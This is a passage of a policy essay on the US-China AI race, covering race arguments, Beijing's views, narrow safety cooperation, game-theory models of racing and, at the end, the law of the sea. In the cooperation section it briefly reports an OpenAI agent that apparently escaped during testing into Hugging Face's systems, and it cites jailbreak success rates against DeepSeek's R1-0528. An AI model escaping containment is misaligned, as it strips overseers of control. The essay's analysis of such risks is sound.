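This argument holds only if the leading country gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, before the others catch up, and then uses it against them. The technology itself gives no reason to expect the leader to use its advantage this way. Americans would not expect catastrophe if Canada were about to win. The technological argument therefore depends on one of the other two for a reason to fear China, and then raises the stakes. If a single contest decides everything, no gain from trade could make up for falling behind, so k becomes enormous.

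Bill Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, makes this case in more detail than Trump or Bessent. In *Promethean Rivalry*, a report first published by CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, he expects AI to transform warfare, governments' power over their citizens, genetic engineering and the risk of catastrophe. He says all four call for cooperation between the superpowers, but he sees little chance of it because Beijing has been so intransigent. He concludes that near-equality is dangerous, because two evenly matched rivals would each lower their standards to keep up, and that the United States should therefore seek "decisive technical superiority".

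Drexel applies the same reasoning to AI catastrophe. He thinks China's poor safety culture is probably the greatest source of risk, despite its government's regulations, and that spreading American AI abroad may therefore do more good than narrow agreements with Beijing. Yet he also wants Washington to expand its diplomacy on military AI, AI in nuclear command and control and, more discreetly, AI safety. Bessent's language suggests he would see less value in such talks.

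Drexel's own history supports a serious objection to pursuing superiority. He observes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived and that decades of stalemate followed. If a lead in AI fades as quickly, the pursuit of superiority would end in the near-equality he fears, after years in which neither government had tried very hard to agree on rules. He would need to explain why an AI lead would last longer. He would also need to explain how superiority protects Americans from losing control of American systems, since America's safety culture could be better than China's and still not be good enough.

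*Transformer* raises a different doubt. It suggests that investors, foundations and technology leaders such as Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, shaped the Biden administration's thinking. A company that wants less regulation or more public money benefits from talk of a race. But that doesn't make the talk false, and not everyone involved stood to profit. Two of the research groups that *Transformer* names, CSET and RAND, had funding from a foundation concerned with global catastrophes.

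### The view from Beijing

The more common Chinese complaint is that Washington has chosen to treat the two countries' interests as opposed. Chinese officials don't usually say that they are opposed by nature. *Is Tragedy the Only Path When It Comes to Politics*, a translated commentary in Watching America written from the Chinese side, argues that American elites have responded to China almost entirely as Mearsheimer advises. It quotes his view that a severe slowdown in China's economy would be bad for American prosperity but good for American security. The commentary accepts his account of what America is doing but not his conclusion that great powers can do nothing else.

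The complaint now extends to AI. A July commentary in the Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, argues that Washington no longer expects to defeat China in one blow and now wants to prolong its lead for as long as possible (quoted in Asia Times, 2026). Phoenix's September commentary calls the American technology blockade a failure and says that Chinese companies make more breakthroughs as it tightens. It points to Chinese models with openly available weights that match leading American ones at a fraction of the price.

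Beijing also retaliates in kind. In June, it responded to the Pentagon's decision to label Chinese technology firms as linked to the military. It put ten American entities, including two rare-earth producers, under export controls and barred 46 American companies from government procurement, according to *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). Each government can call its own measures defensive, much as Britain and Germany did with their navies.

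Some Chinese commentators extend the suspicion to AI safety. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong quoted by *Asia Times*, predicted that the September talks would produce only "toothless risk management clauses". He said Washington would not budge on export controls or access to technology, and was using the talks to promote global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. Drexel reports that some people in developing countries similarly fear strict safety rules could stop them from making full use of AI, and that Beijing has encouraged this view at America's expense.

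Bessent, the American in charge of the safety talks, has given Chinese officials more reason to suspect that the talks are a way of using American leverage. In June he called China getting ahead "the biggest risk to AI", above safety or job losses, and said that the Chinese were willing to talk only because the United States was in front (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

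Chen's claim is right only if the rules Washington wants would do more to hold China back than to prevent disasters, and some might. But a rule can favour the country that wrote it and still protect both, like Stein's rule for Cadillacs. If terrorists could misuse a powerful model against Shanghai as easily as against Chicago, China would gain from a safeguard even if Americans had drafted it. Unfair terms would give Beijing reason to bargain hard over the rules, and so far it has been willing to talk. In May, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the two countries needed to work together on governing AI.

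## The case for cooperating on a few dangers while competing on the rest

A third view is that Chinese and American interests conflict on most large questions but coincide on a few dangers, which the two governments can cooperate on without settling their other disputes. People who hold this view don't expect the rivalry to end. Heath and Thompson (2018), in *Avoiding U.S.-China Competition Is Futile*, argued that plans to defuse it would probably fail because they ignored its structural causes, but that needlessly aggressive strategies would also be dangerous. More recent versions of this view focus on AI.

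### Bessent's November speech

Scott Bessent gave the official American version of this argument on 10 November 2026, at the annual dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. "Our interests will not always coincide," he said, and "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences. But he described new AI talks in which the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models and warn each other of serious incidents. He said the relationship would depend on recognising "where common purpose must prevail over competing interests" (Lawder and Freifeld, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

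Bessent divided trade in much the same way. He said the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple" (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026) and described plans for lower tariffs on $30 billion of "non-sensitive" goods in each direction.

Two months earlier he had told a Breitbart audience that nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI. His November audience favoured engagement and a summit was a week away, so some of the change was probably tact. But the two statements are compatible, because a government can want to stay ahead and also want a warning when a rival's model goes wrong.

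Cooperation and competition would conflict if preventing a disaster required the leading country to slow down. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. So far his administration has mostly cooperated on precautions that do little to weaken its position in the race.

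### What rivals could do without trusting each other

In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, proposes that the two countries work together only on AI failures that cross borders. If a self-driving car crashes in Shenzhen or San Francisco, the damage is local and local law can deal with it. The same goes for biased algorithms and privacy. But a model that helps someone design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks endangers people everywhere. For these dangers, Castro suggests tracking incidents and running joint exercises in which researchers try to make models misbehave.

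He argues that this needs "only technical competence and coordination", not shared laws, trust or political alignment. Countries have made their own rules on genetically modified crops, gene editing and stem-cell research, and he expects them to do the same with AI. He also sees a commercial motive, because a major disaster could bring sweeping restrictions and duplicate testing requirements in other countries, slowing both American and Chinese companies.

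Gene editing only partly supports Castro's argument. Knight and Singer (2026) recall in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an outcry abroad, China punished him and brought many of its rules into line with European and North American ones, at least on paper. No treaty required this, so Castro is right that countries can do without one. But shared research alone would not have stopped the next such experiment. Similarly, two governments could agree on how dangerous an AI model is, and one could still let a company release it.

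Xiao Qian, whose doubts about an AI race came up earlier, makes a similar case from Beijing. Her *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026) follows the International AI Safety Report in dividing the risks into three groups. She considers misuse by terrorists and criminals the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and suggests that the governments list the kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits to AI-enabled cyberattacks. For malfunctions, a joint working group could compare testing and reporting methods. The third group, harm to society as a whole, includes effects on children and jobs. She thinks it may be the least politically sensitive, though it is also the furthest from catastrophe.

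In Xiao's best example, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Anyone could already download the model, so no government had to negotiate for that help.

### Coordination and cooperation

The argument relies on a difference between coordination and cooperation, although its supporters use the words loosely and Castro uses both for the same proposals. Coordination is enough when neither side gains by backing out, as at Stein's crossroads or when two governments agree on a radio frequency for emergencies. Cooperation in the stronger sense, as in Stein's example of arms limits, requires each side to give up something it would rather keep, such as a weapon or a head start, if the other does the same.

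Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues, according to China Daily, that the two countries can reduce AI risks without broad trust, strategic alignment or any compromise on national interests. This is plausible for a shared vocabulary or a list of emergency contacts, but less so for reporting incidents, which Castro and Xiao both want. A government that admits it has lost control of a model embarrasses itself and may reveal a weakness that the other side's hackers could exploit, so it will be tempted to keep quiet. An agreement to delay a dangerous model would be harder still, because each side would do best if only the other one waited.

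Rivals can do something useful without trust, as these writers argue, but the measures that need the least trust also restrain the two governments least.

### When the same technology serves safety and power

Even a government willing to share safety research might hesitate if doing so would strengthen its rival. Knight and Singer propose sharing methods of looking for dangers without sharing the results. For example, one way to test a model is to see whether its advice helps people with different levels of expertise make a dangerous compound in a secure laboratory. The two countries could discuss how to run such an experiment safely, and which harmless substances to use in place of dangerous ones, without revealing how their experts get the advice out of the model or what knowledge would make it dangerous.

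Knight and Singer would also allow talks about safeguards added around a model, such as content filters and restrictions on use. They would exclude anything that requires access to the model's inner workings, because that access might reveal how it was built.

Supporters of cooperation point out that American scientists told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI is a harder case, because a lock that stops a rogue officer from launching a missile doesn't improve the missile. A method for making AI agents follow instructions reliably might reduce the risk of loss of control, but it would also make the agents more useful to an army.

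Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and Grace Werner concede much of this. Their *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) argues that both countries obviously want humanity to survive, but that their interests diverge over who gains more and how power is distributed. They would therefore have Washington compete hard while working with Beijing on catastrophic risks. But they reject any simple rule that countries should share safety and compete on capabilities, because in practice the two are "deeply intertwined". They argue that nuclear technology had the same problem, and that Washington and Moscow still signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines while competing to sell reactors abroad.

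This precedent shows that countries can reach agreements about a technology that has two uses. The arms control agreements were about power, so they don't show that safety was separate from it. They count as cooperation in the stronger sense because they limited weapons that each side wanted.

Knight and Singer's rule leaves more room for cooperation on misuse than on loss of control, although loss of control could be just as disastrous for both countries. A content filter might keep a terrorist from getting instructions for a pathogen, but it would do much less about a system that acted against its own operators. Finding out why a system does that may require examining the inner workings that Knight and Singer want to keep secret.

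Americans have a selfish reason to help China with at least one danger, the misuse of AI models. Knight and Singer cite American government research on R1-0528, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard tricks for getting around safeguards produced harmful responses 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems. People anywhere can use such a model, so better Chinese safeguards would protect Americans too. That protection would be weaker if users could remove the safeguards, so Castro also wants joint research on preventing that.

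### Keeping the talks apart from the quarrel

Knight and Singer want a narrow conversation about AI risks, separate from the ups and downs of the wider relationship. The two governments' first official AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, were discouraging. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Knight and Singer blame the failure on this mismatch, and suggest involving researchers from outside government who have technical knowledge and access to officials. But better experts might not have solved the problem, since the Chinese diplomats may have brought up chips to link them to AI risks.

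More than two years later, Xiao was still waiting for a second round of talks. She describes the main obstacles as "less technical than political" and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. This is sensible advice, but it would be unnecessary if the talks were separate from the wider competition.

Xiao also shows how suspicion has spread to security. Washington has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, stopped its staff from using the model. A warning about a rival's AI may be a genuine safety notice or a way to keep out its products, and the rival can't easily tell which.

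In *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025) also want to make the competition less dangerous without ending it, but they doubt that cooperation should start with common dangers. They think conflicting interests and deep mistrust drive the rivalry, and warn that work on shared concerns such as pandemics "will be subverted if the overall relationship becomes dangerously hostile". They would start with the disputes, including Taiwan and the South China Sea, and look for rules that both sides could accept for a few years. They admit that this is hard, because America mostly wants to preserve the status quo and China wants to change it. RAND, the American research organisation that published the report, has since withdrawn it "for further review".

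Still, they list a deeper dialogue on AI among the near-term steps, but put detailed work on loss of control among the bolder ones that must wait for relations to improve. Events partly support this order, since the new AI talks came out of the same summits that dealt with tariffs and soybeans. But Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that nuclear weapons should stay under human control, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recalls in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. The two countries were then in a bitter dispute over chips. Some agreements are evidently possible even when relations are bad, although this one required neither government to give up anything it was known to want.

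### Too much, or too little

American hawks think this position concedes too much. Mazarr and colleagues quote Mike Gallagher's argument that persistently seeking dialogue instead of containment "feeds Xi Jinping's appetite for conquest and invites war". They reply that one strategy can include both firmness and stability, since the United States can state what it won't tolerate and still keep a crisis line open. That seems right about crisis lines, which don't weaken anyone's forces.

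He is harder to answer on what Beijing might want in return. Brundage and Werner say that Washington should try to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Party's authority. Gallagher and Pottinger would see this as giving up part of the victory they want. Brundage and Werner are more worried that the Party, if it thought American AI threatened its survival, might cut corners on safety or speed up plans to invade Taiwan. Whether the reassurance is worth giving depends on how likely Washington is to succeed in changing China's government, and on how much danger it would accept in trying.

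Chinese officials tend to think the position offers too little. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke at the same dinner as Bessent and repeated Beijing's formula that "cooperation is the mainstay", according to *Chinese envoy urges joint efforts to advance steady, sustained development* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Bessent wanted to base relations on "balance and reciprocity", while Xie kept to September's wording, which puts "respect" first, and explained that respect meant observing red lines. Xinhua's report on Bessent's speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions shared risks and shared prosperity but leaves out his remark that interests would not always coincide.

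In an interview that autumn, Xie had also urged Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI, as *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports. Beijing might well ask why it should help with the dangers that worry Americans while America withholds advanced chips. Bessent gave it more reason to ask in May, when he said the plan was to put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

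Castro would reply that an AI disaster would hurt China too. This is a good reason for Beijing to accept precautions that require little sacrifice, whatever happens over chips, but a weaker reason to accept those that require a large one. If Washington wanted China to delay a valuable model, Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return. Looser export controls would be an obvious request, and the two governments would then be bargaining over safety and power together.

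## How a shared fear of catastrophe can still lead to a race

Two governments can both see an AI catastrophe as the worst possible outcome and still race towards it. An example with invented numbers shows how. It uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Suppose China and the United States must each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. Each values a catastrophe at 0, trailing its rival at 20, parity at 60 and leading at 100. If both make the same choice, they end up at parity, and if only one races, it leads. These values and the probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn against putting much weight on the numbers in such payoff tables beyond their order.

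### The prisoner's dilemma

Let the chance of catastrophe be 5 percent if both hold back, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. A government's expected payoff is the value of its position multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens. If both hold back, each gets 0.95 × 60, or 57. A lone racer gets 0.8 × 100, or 80, and leaves its rival with 0.8 × 20, or 16. If both race, each gets 0.6 × 60, or 36. The American payoff comes first in each cell:

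| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 57, 57 | 16, 80 |
| **US races** | 80, 16 | 36, 36 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. Racing gets it 80 instead of 57 if China holds back, and 36 instead of 16 if China also races. The same is true for China. Both therefore race, which raises the chance of the outcome they most fear from 5 to 40 percent and leaves each with 36 instead of the 57 each would get if both held back.

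This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950, according to the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they stay silent than if they betray each other.

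Greminger's point that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe is true of both governments in this example, but they still have reason to race. Trust doesn't remove that reason, because a government that was certain its rival would hold back would gain 23 by racing, slightly more than the 20 it would gain if its rival also raced.

### The stag hunt

Now make racing more dangerous, with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if one country races and 70 percent if both do:

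| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 57, 57 | 10, 50 |
| **US races** | 50, 10 | 18, 18 |

A government that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back too, since it gets 57 rather than 50. But a government that expects its rival to race still prefers to race, since it gets 18 rather than 10. This is a stag hunt, the situation of Rousseau's hunters. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and both governments prefer mutual restraint, so they need only enough trust to choose it. Compared with racing, holding back leaves a government 7 better off if its rival also holds back and 8 worse off if its rival races. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back is above 8 in 15, or about 53 percent.

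With these values, mutual restraint is stable only if one government racing alone would create more than a 43 percent chance of catastrophe. This threshold is very high partly because a catastrophe in the example is only 20 points worse than second place. If a catastrophe were worth −400, the threshold would fall to about 13 percent. Each government would then hold back regardless of what the other did, even with the original risks of 20 and 40 percent.

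*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for when a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, becomes a stag hunt. This happens once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be, both compared with nobody building superintelligence. The threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. By this rule, even people who think catastrophe is unlikely may have reason to want a mutual pause.

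### The fear of coming second

Bessent's claim that there would be no "day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race amounts to valuing second place at about 0, the same as a catastrophe. Suppose both governments think this way. Parity may then also be worth less. If being level means having an even chance of ending up ahead or behind, its value is the average of 100 and 0, which is 50. (The earlier figure of 60 is the average of 100 and 20.) With the risks still at 50 and 70 percent, the payoffs become:

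| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 47.5, 47.5 | 0, 50 |
| **US races** | 50, 0 | 15, 15 |

Racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does, so the game has changed from a stag hunt back to a prisoner's dilemma, even though catastrophe is just as likely as before. How bad coming second seems can therefore affect the decision to race as much as the likelihood of catastrophe.

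This depends on what restraint leads to. If it leads to a lasting balance in which nobody comes second, parity can keep its value of 60 however bad losing would be. Mutual restraint is then still worth more than racing alone, 57 against 50, and the game remains a stag hunt. But the fear of losing makes trust harder. A government that holds back while its rival races now gets 0 instead of 10, so it would need to be 72 percent sure that its rival will hold back too, up from 53 percent.

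*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise concludes that the fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it assumes that if both countries pause, nobody builds superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues assume that two cautious countries continue at a normal pace until one of them wins, so the fear of losing matters in their model. A government terrified of losing might therefore agree to stop the race but refuse to only slow it down.

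### Chicken

Return to the original values, with second place worth 20 and parity 60. Let a lone racer bring a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, but let two racers bring 90 percent, perhaps because they would drop every precaution to keep up with each other:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 57, 57 | 16, 80 |
| **US races** | 80, 16 | 6, 6 |

Each government wants to race if the other holds back. If the other races, it would rather hold back and come second, which is worth 16 to it, than race too, which is worth 6. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

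In the game of chicken, a driver gains by convincing the other that he won't swerve. A government could try this by spending so much on AI, or promising so loudly never to slow down, that its rival gives way. It would then be using the danger both sides fear to put pressure on its rival, as in Schelling's example of a strike. But if both sides commit themselves at once, they crash. This tactic also makes such promises hard to interpret, because a leader who rules out slowing down may mean it or may hope that the rival will slow down instead.

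One rivalry can contain all of these games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is roughly right, China and the United States could find it fairly easy to agree on safety testing but still be unable to agree on how fast to develop AI.

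### Hostility, numbers and knowledge

A developer can cut corners by degrees, so a choice between racing and holding back is a simplification. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rivals would give up. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

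The model also has a number for "enmity", e. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. If there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(e × n)

as long as µ is smaller than e × n, and zero otherwise. With µ at 1, two teams at full enmity face a 50 percent chance of disaster. Halving their enmity removes the danger entirely, while adding three more teams raises it to 80 percent. Valuing second place at 20 out of 100 corresponds to an enmity of 0.8, which gives two teams a 37.5 percent chance of disaster. So hostility alone can make the same technology much more dangerous, even if nobody wants an accident.

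More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about the teams' capabilities usually increases the danger. If two fully hostile teams learn their own and each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But in the model each team chooses only once, so neither can slow down in response to the other slowing down.

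*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why competitors go too fast. They want the prize for arriving first, and each counts only its own share of the harm its speed might do. The model covers three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating the work of software engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the comparison is more useful than the figures. On average, the contest for the prize accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in risk.

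Gan also found that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company, because its rivals slow down only partly. Countries could have the same two motives, since each would want the lead and might count only its own dead. If so, neither country could make itself very safe by slowing down alone.

### A dilemma or a lack of trust?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. These beliefs make a race attractive, but the paper argues that they also make it extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the data centres of a country that was about to win. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it.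 Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their country, which in America's case would end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table seems to swap the last two numbers. As printed, holding back would be the best choice in every case.) With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will. They therefore think that checks on compliance could be enough even if they are far from perfect.

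That threshold is low because a lone racer gains little. In the stag hunt above, racing alone was worth nearly as much as mutual restraint, and the threshold was 53 percent. Someone who thinks a winner could probably avoid both war and loss of control will choose payoffs closer to those, or payoffs that make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman also describe how a government that cares only about its own survival could risk everyone's. Suppose Washington is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if Washington stops, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent would make stopping the better choice.

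Abraham and colleagues reduce the question to one inequality. They consider a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all of the mental work that matters to an economy or an army. A is the value of getting it first, B the value of getting it second, and c the expected harm to both countries if either rushes. If one country rushes and the other doesn't, x is the chance that the cautious one still wins. The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

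(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a stag hunt if the left side is smaller than c. The left side is what a country can expect to gain by rushing while its rival is cautious. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, it is 0.2 × 80, or 16. An expected harm of 10 would then leave the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, and a harm of 20 would put them in a stag hunt.

Abraham and colleagues consider the game of chicken an unrealistic model for AGI. But they assume that the harm is the same whether one country rushes or both do, and they acknowledge that changing this assumption would produce a different game.

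*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country is more capable than the other, and assumes that racing brings a 15 percent chance of losing control. In one case, the leader would rather pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance of overtaking. In this model, a longer American lead would make restraint easier for Washington and harder for Beijing. This complicates Trump's suggestion that being ahead helps with the risks, because a lead doesn't protect anyone from an accident caused by a rival desperate to catch up.

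Roussel and colleagues give formulas for how bad losing control must seem before a pause makes sense for two equal countries. On a scale where victory is worth 1 and total defeat 0, countries that are moderately unsure whether they can build superintelligence have a stable mutual pause once they value losing control at about −0.8 or lower. At about −2.2, each would pause even if the other raced. If they are more confident of success, these thresholds fall to about −1.6 and −8.9. Greater confidence therefore makes restraint harder, and AI's rapid progress could increase that confidence along with the fear of disaster.

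Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of catastrophe is growing, and cite open letters from scientists, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that many people are worried, but not how leaders would weigh the danger against losing to a rival.

### When rivals can watch and respond

Real governments make many choices over time and can respond to what they see each other do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to racing partly because it makes a country's opponent more likely to race too. Governments' responses to each other can also support restraint.

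If the prisoner's dilemma above is repeated every year, each government can promise to hold back until the other races, and then to race forever. A government that breaks this agreement gets 80 once and 36 in every later year, instead of 57 every year. Keeping the agreement is better if the government values next year's return at more than about 52 percent of this year's. The threat to race forever is weaker in an AI race, because if the first country to build AGI wins for good, there is no later round in which to punish it. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings high returns in the meantime.

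*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of the safety research, and may grow as it gets further ahead. The companies race if the danger is low and keep pace with the safety research if it is high. When the danger is in between, either can happen, and both companies would prefer the slower path, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between China and the United States.

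In this model, restraint is easier to sustain when companies can see what their rivals are doing. A company that can hide its newest systems can build a larger lead before its rival finds out, so at middling levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the rival finds out quickly. This doesn't contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams learn how close the race is but can't react to each other's conduct. A competitor may be alarmed to learn how strong its rival is, but reassured to see that the rival has slowed down.

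Being able to see whether a rival has stopped is not always enough to prevent a race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and considers the possibility that a rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If the companies trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring can even do harm when trust is moderate, because a company that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second.

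*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that once a race is under way, even the prospect of an enormous shared disaster won't deter anyone. Waiting wouldn't protect a country, because it would still suffer from a catastrophe its rival caused. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were 90 percent whatever either government did, and leading were worth 10, parity 6 and trailing 2. Both governments would race. Making the catastrophe worse would lower every payoff by the same amount and change neither government's choice.

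Tan's reasoning is sound if holding back does almost nothing to reduce the danger and coming second is worth almost nothing. But if a second racer greatly increases the risk, as in the game of chicken, a government does protect itself by staying out. So whether Tan is right about China and the United States depends on how much danger each country adds by joining the other's race, and on whether second place would be as hopeless as Bessent suggests.

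There is a little evidence about how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice added to a player's own risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and there was weaker evidence that they also chose it more often when they were behind. The researchers hadn't planned these last two comparisons in advance. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is better evidence about the fear of losing than about the fear of a shared disaster.

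### What the numbers leave out

All the tables above assume that both governments see the same risks. Suppose instead that one believes the risks are 20 and 40 percent, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the other believes they are 50 and 70 percent, as in the stag hunt. The less worried government will race whatever its rival does. The more worried one would prefer mutual restraint, but if it knows what its rival believes, it will race too, because its payoff is then 18 from racing and 10 from restraint. One government's optimism is therefore enough to start a race that the other thinks will probably end in catastrophe.

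A false belief about the rival's plans could do the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that Americans who oppose a pause point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's ambitions don't show what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered to stop.

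The tables also treat the payoffs as fixed, although governments can change them by treaty. Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe AI and sharing the winner's prize. Liability would be hard to impose on a superpower, but sharing could be powerful. Take the prisoner's dilemma above, with risks of 20 and 40 percent, and suppose that a leader must give 30 of its 100 points to the country behind it. Leading is then worth 70 and trailing 50:

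| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 57, 57 | 40, 56 |
| **US races** | 56, 40 | 36, 36 |

Each government now does better by holding back, whatever the other does, even though the technology is no safer and the two sides trust each other no more than before. But this works only if both believe the winner would pay, and a country with a decisive lead could refuse.

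## Freedom of the seas: agreement on Hormuz, dispute in the South China Sea

The record at sea offers evidence of what China and the United States do in practice when they want the same thing, which invented payoffs cannot provide. Both governments say they support freedom of navigation, the right of ships of all states to use the high seas and international straits. In 2026 a war nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and both presidents called for reopening it. That October, the Chinese navy tracked an American warship near a reef in the South China Sea, and Beijing demanded that such visits stop.

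### What the law allows

The rules come mostly from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gives a coastal state less control the farther a ship is from its shore.

A state's territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from its coast. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through it, so they may cross if they keep moving and don't threaten the state. In international straits such as Hormuz, the convention gives ships (including warships) and aircraft a stronger right, "transit passage", which coastal states can't suspend. A coastal state may charge a ship for a specific service, such as a pilot, but not merely for passing through its territorial sea.

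The exclusive economic zone (EEZ) lies farther out, up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, and the coastal state controls its fish, oil, gas and scientific research. Other countries' ships and aircraft may still travel freely there. The convention does not specify whether they may also gather intelligence or hold military exercises.

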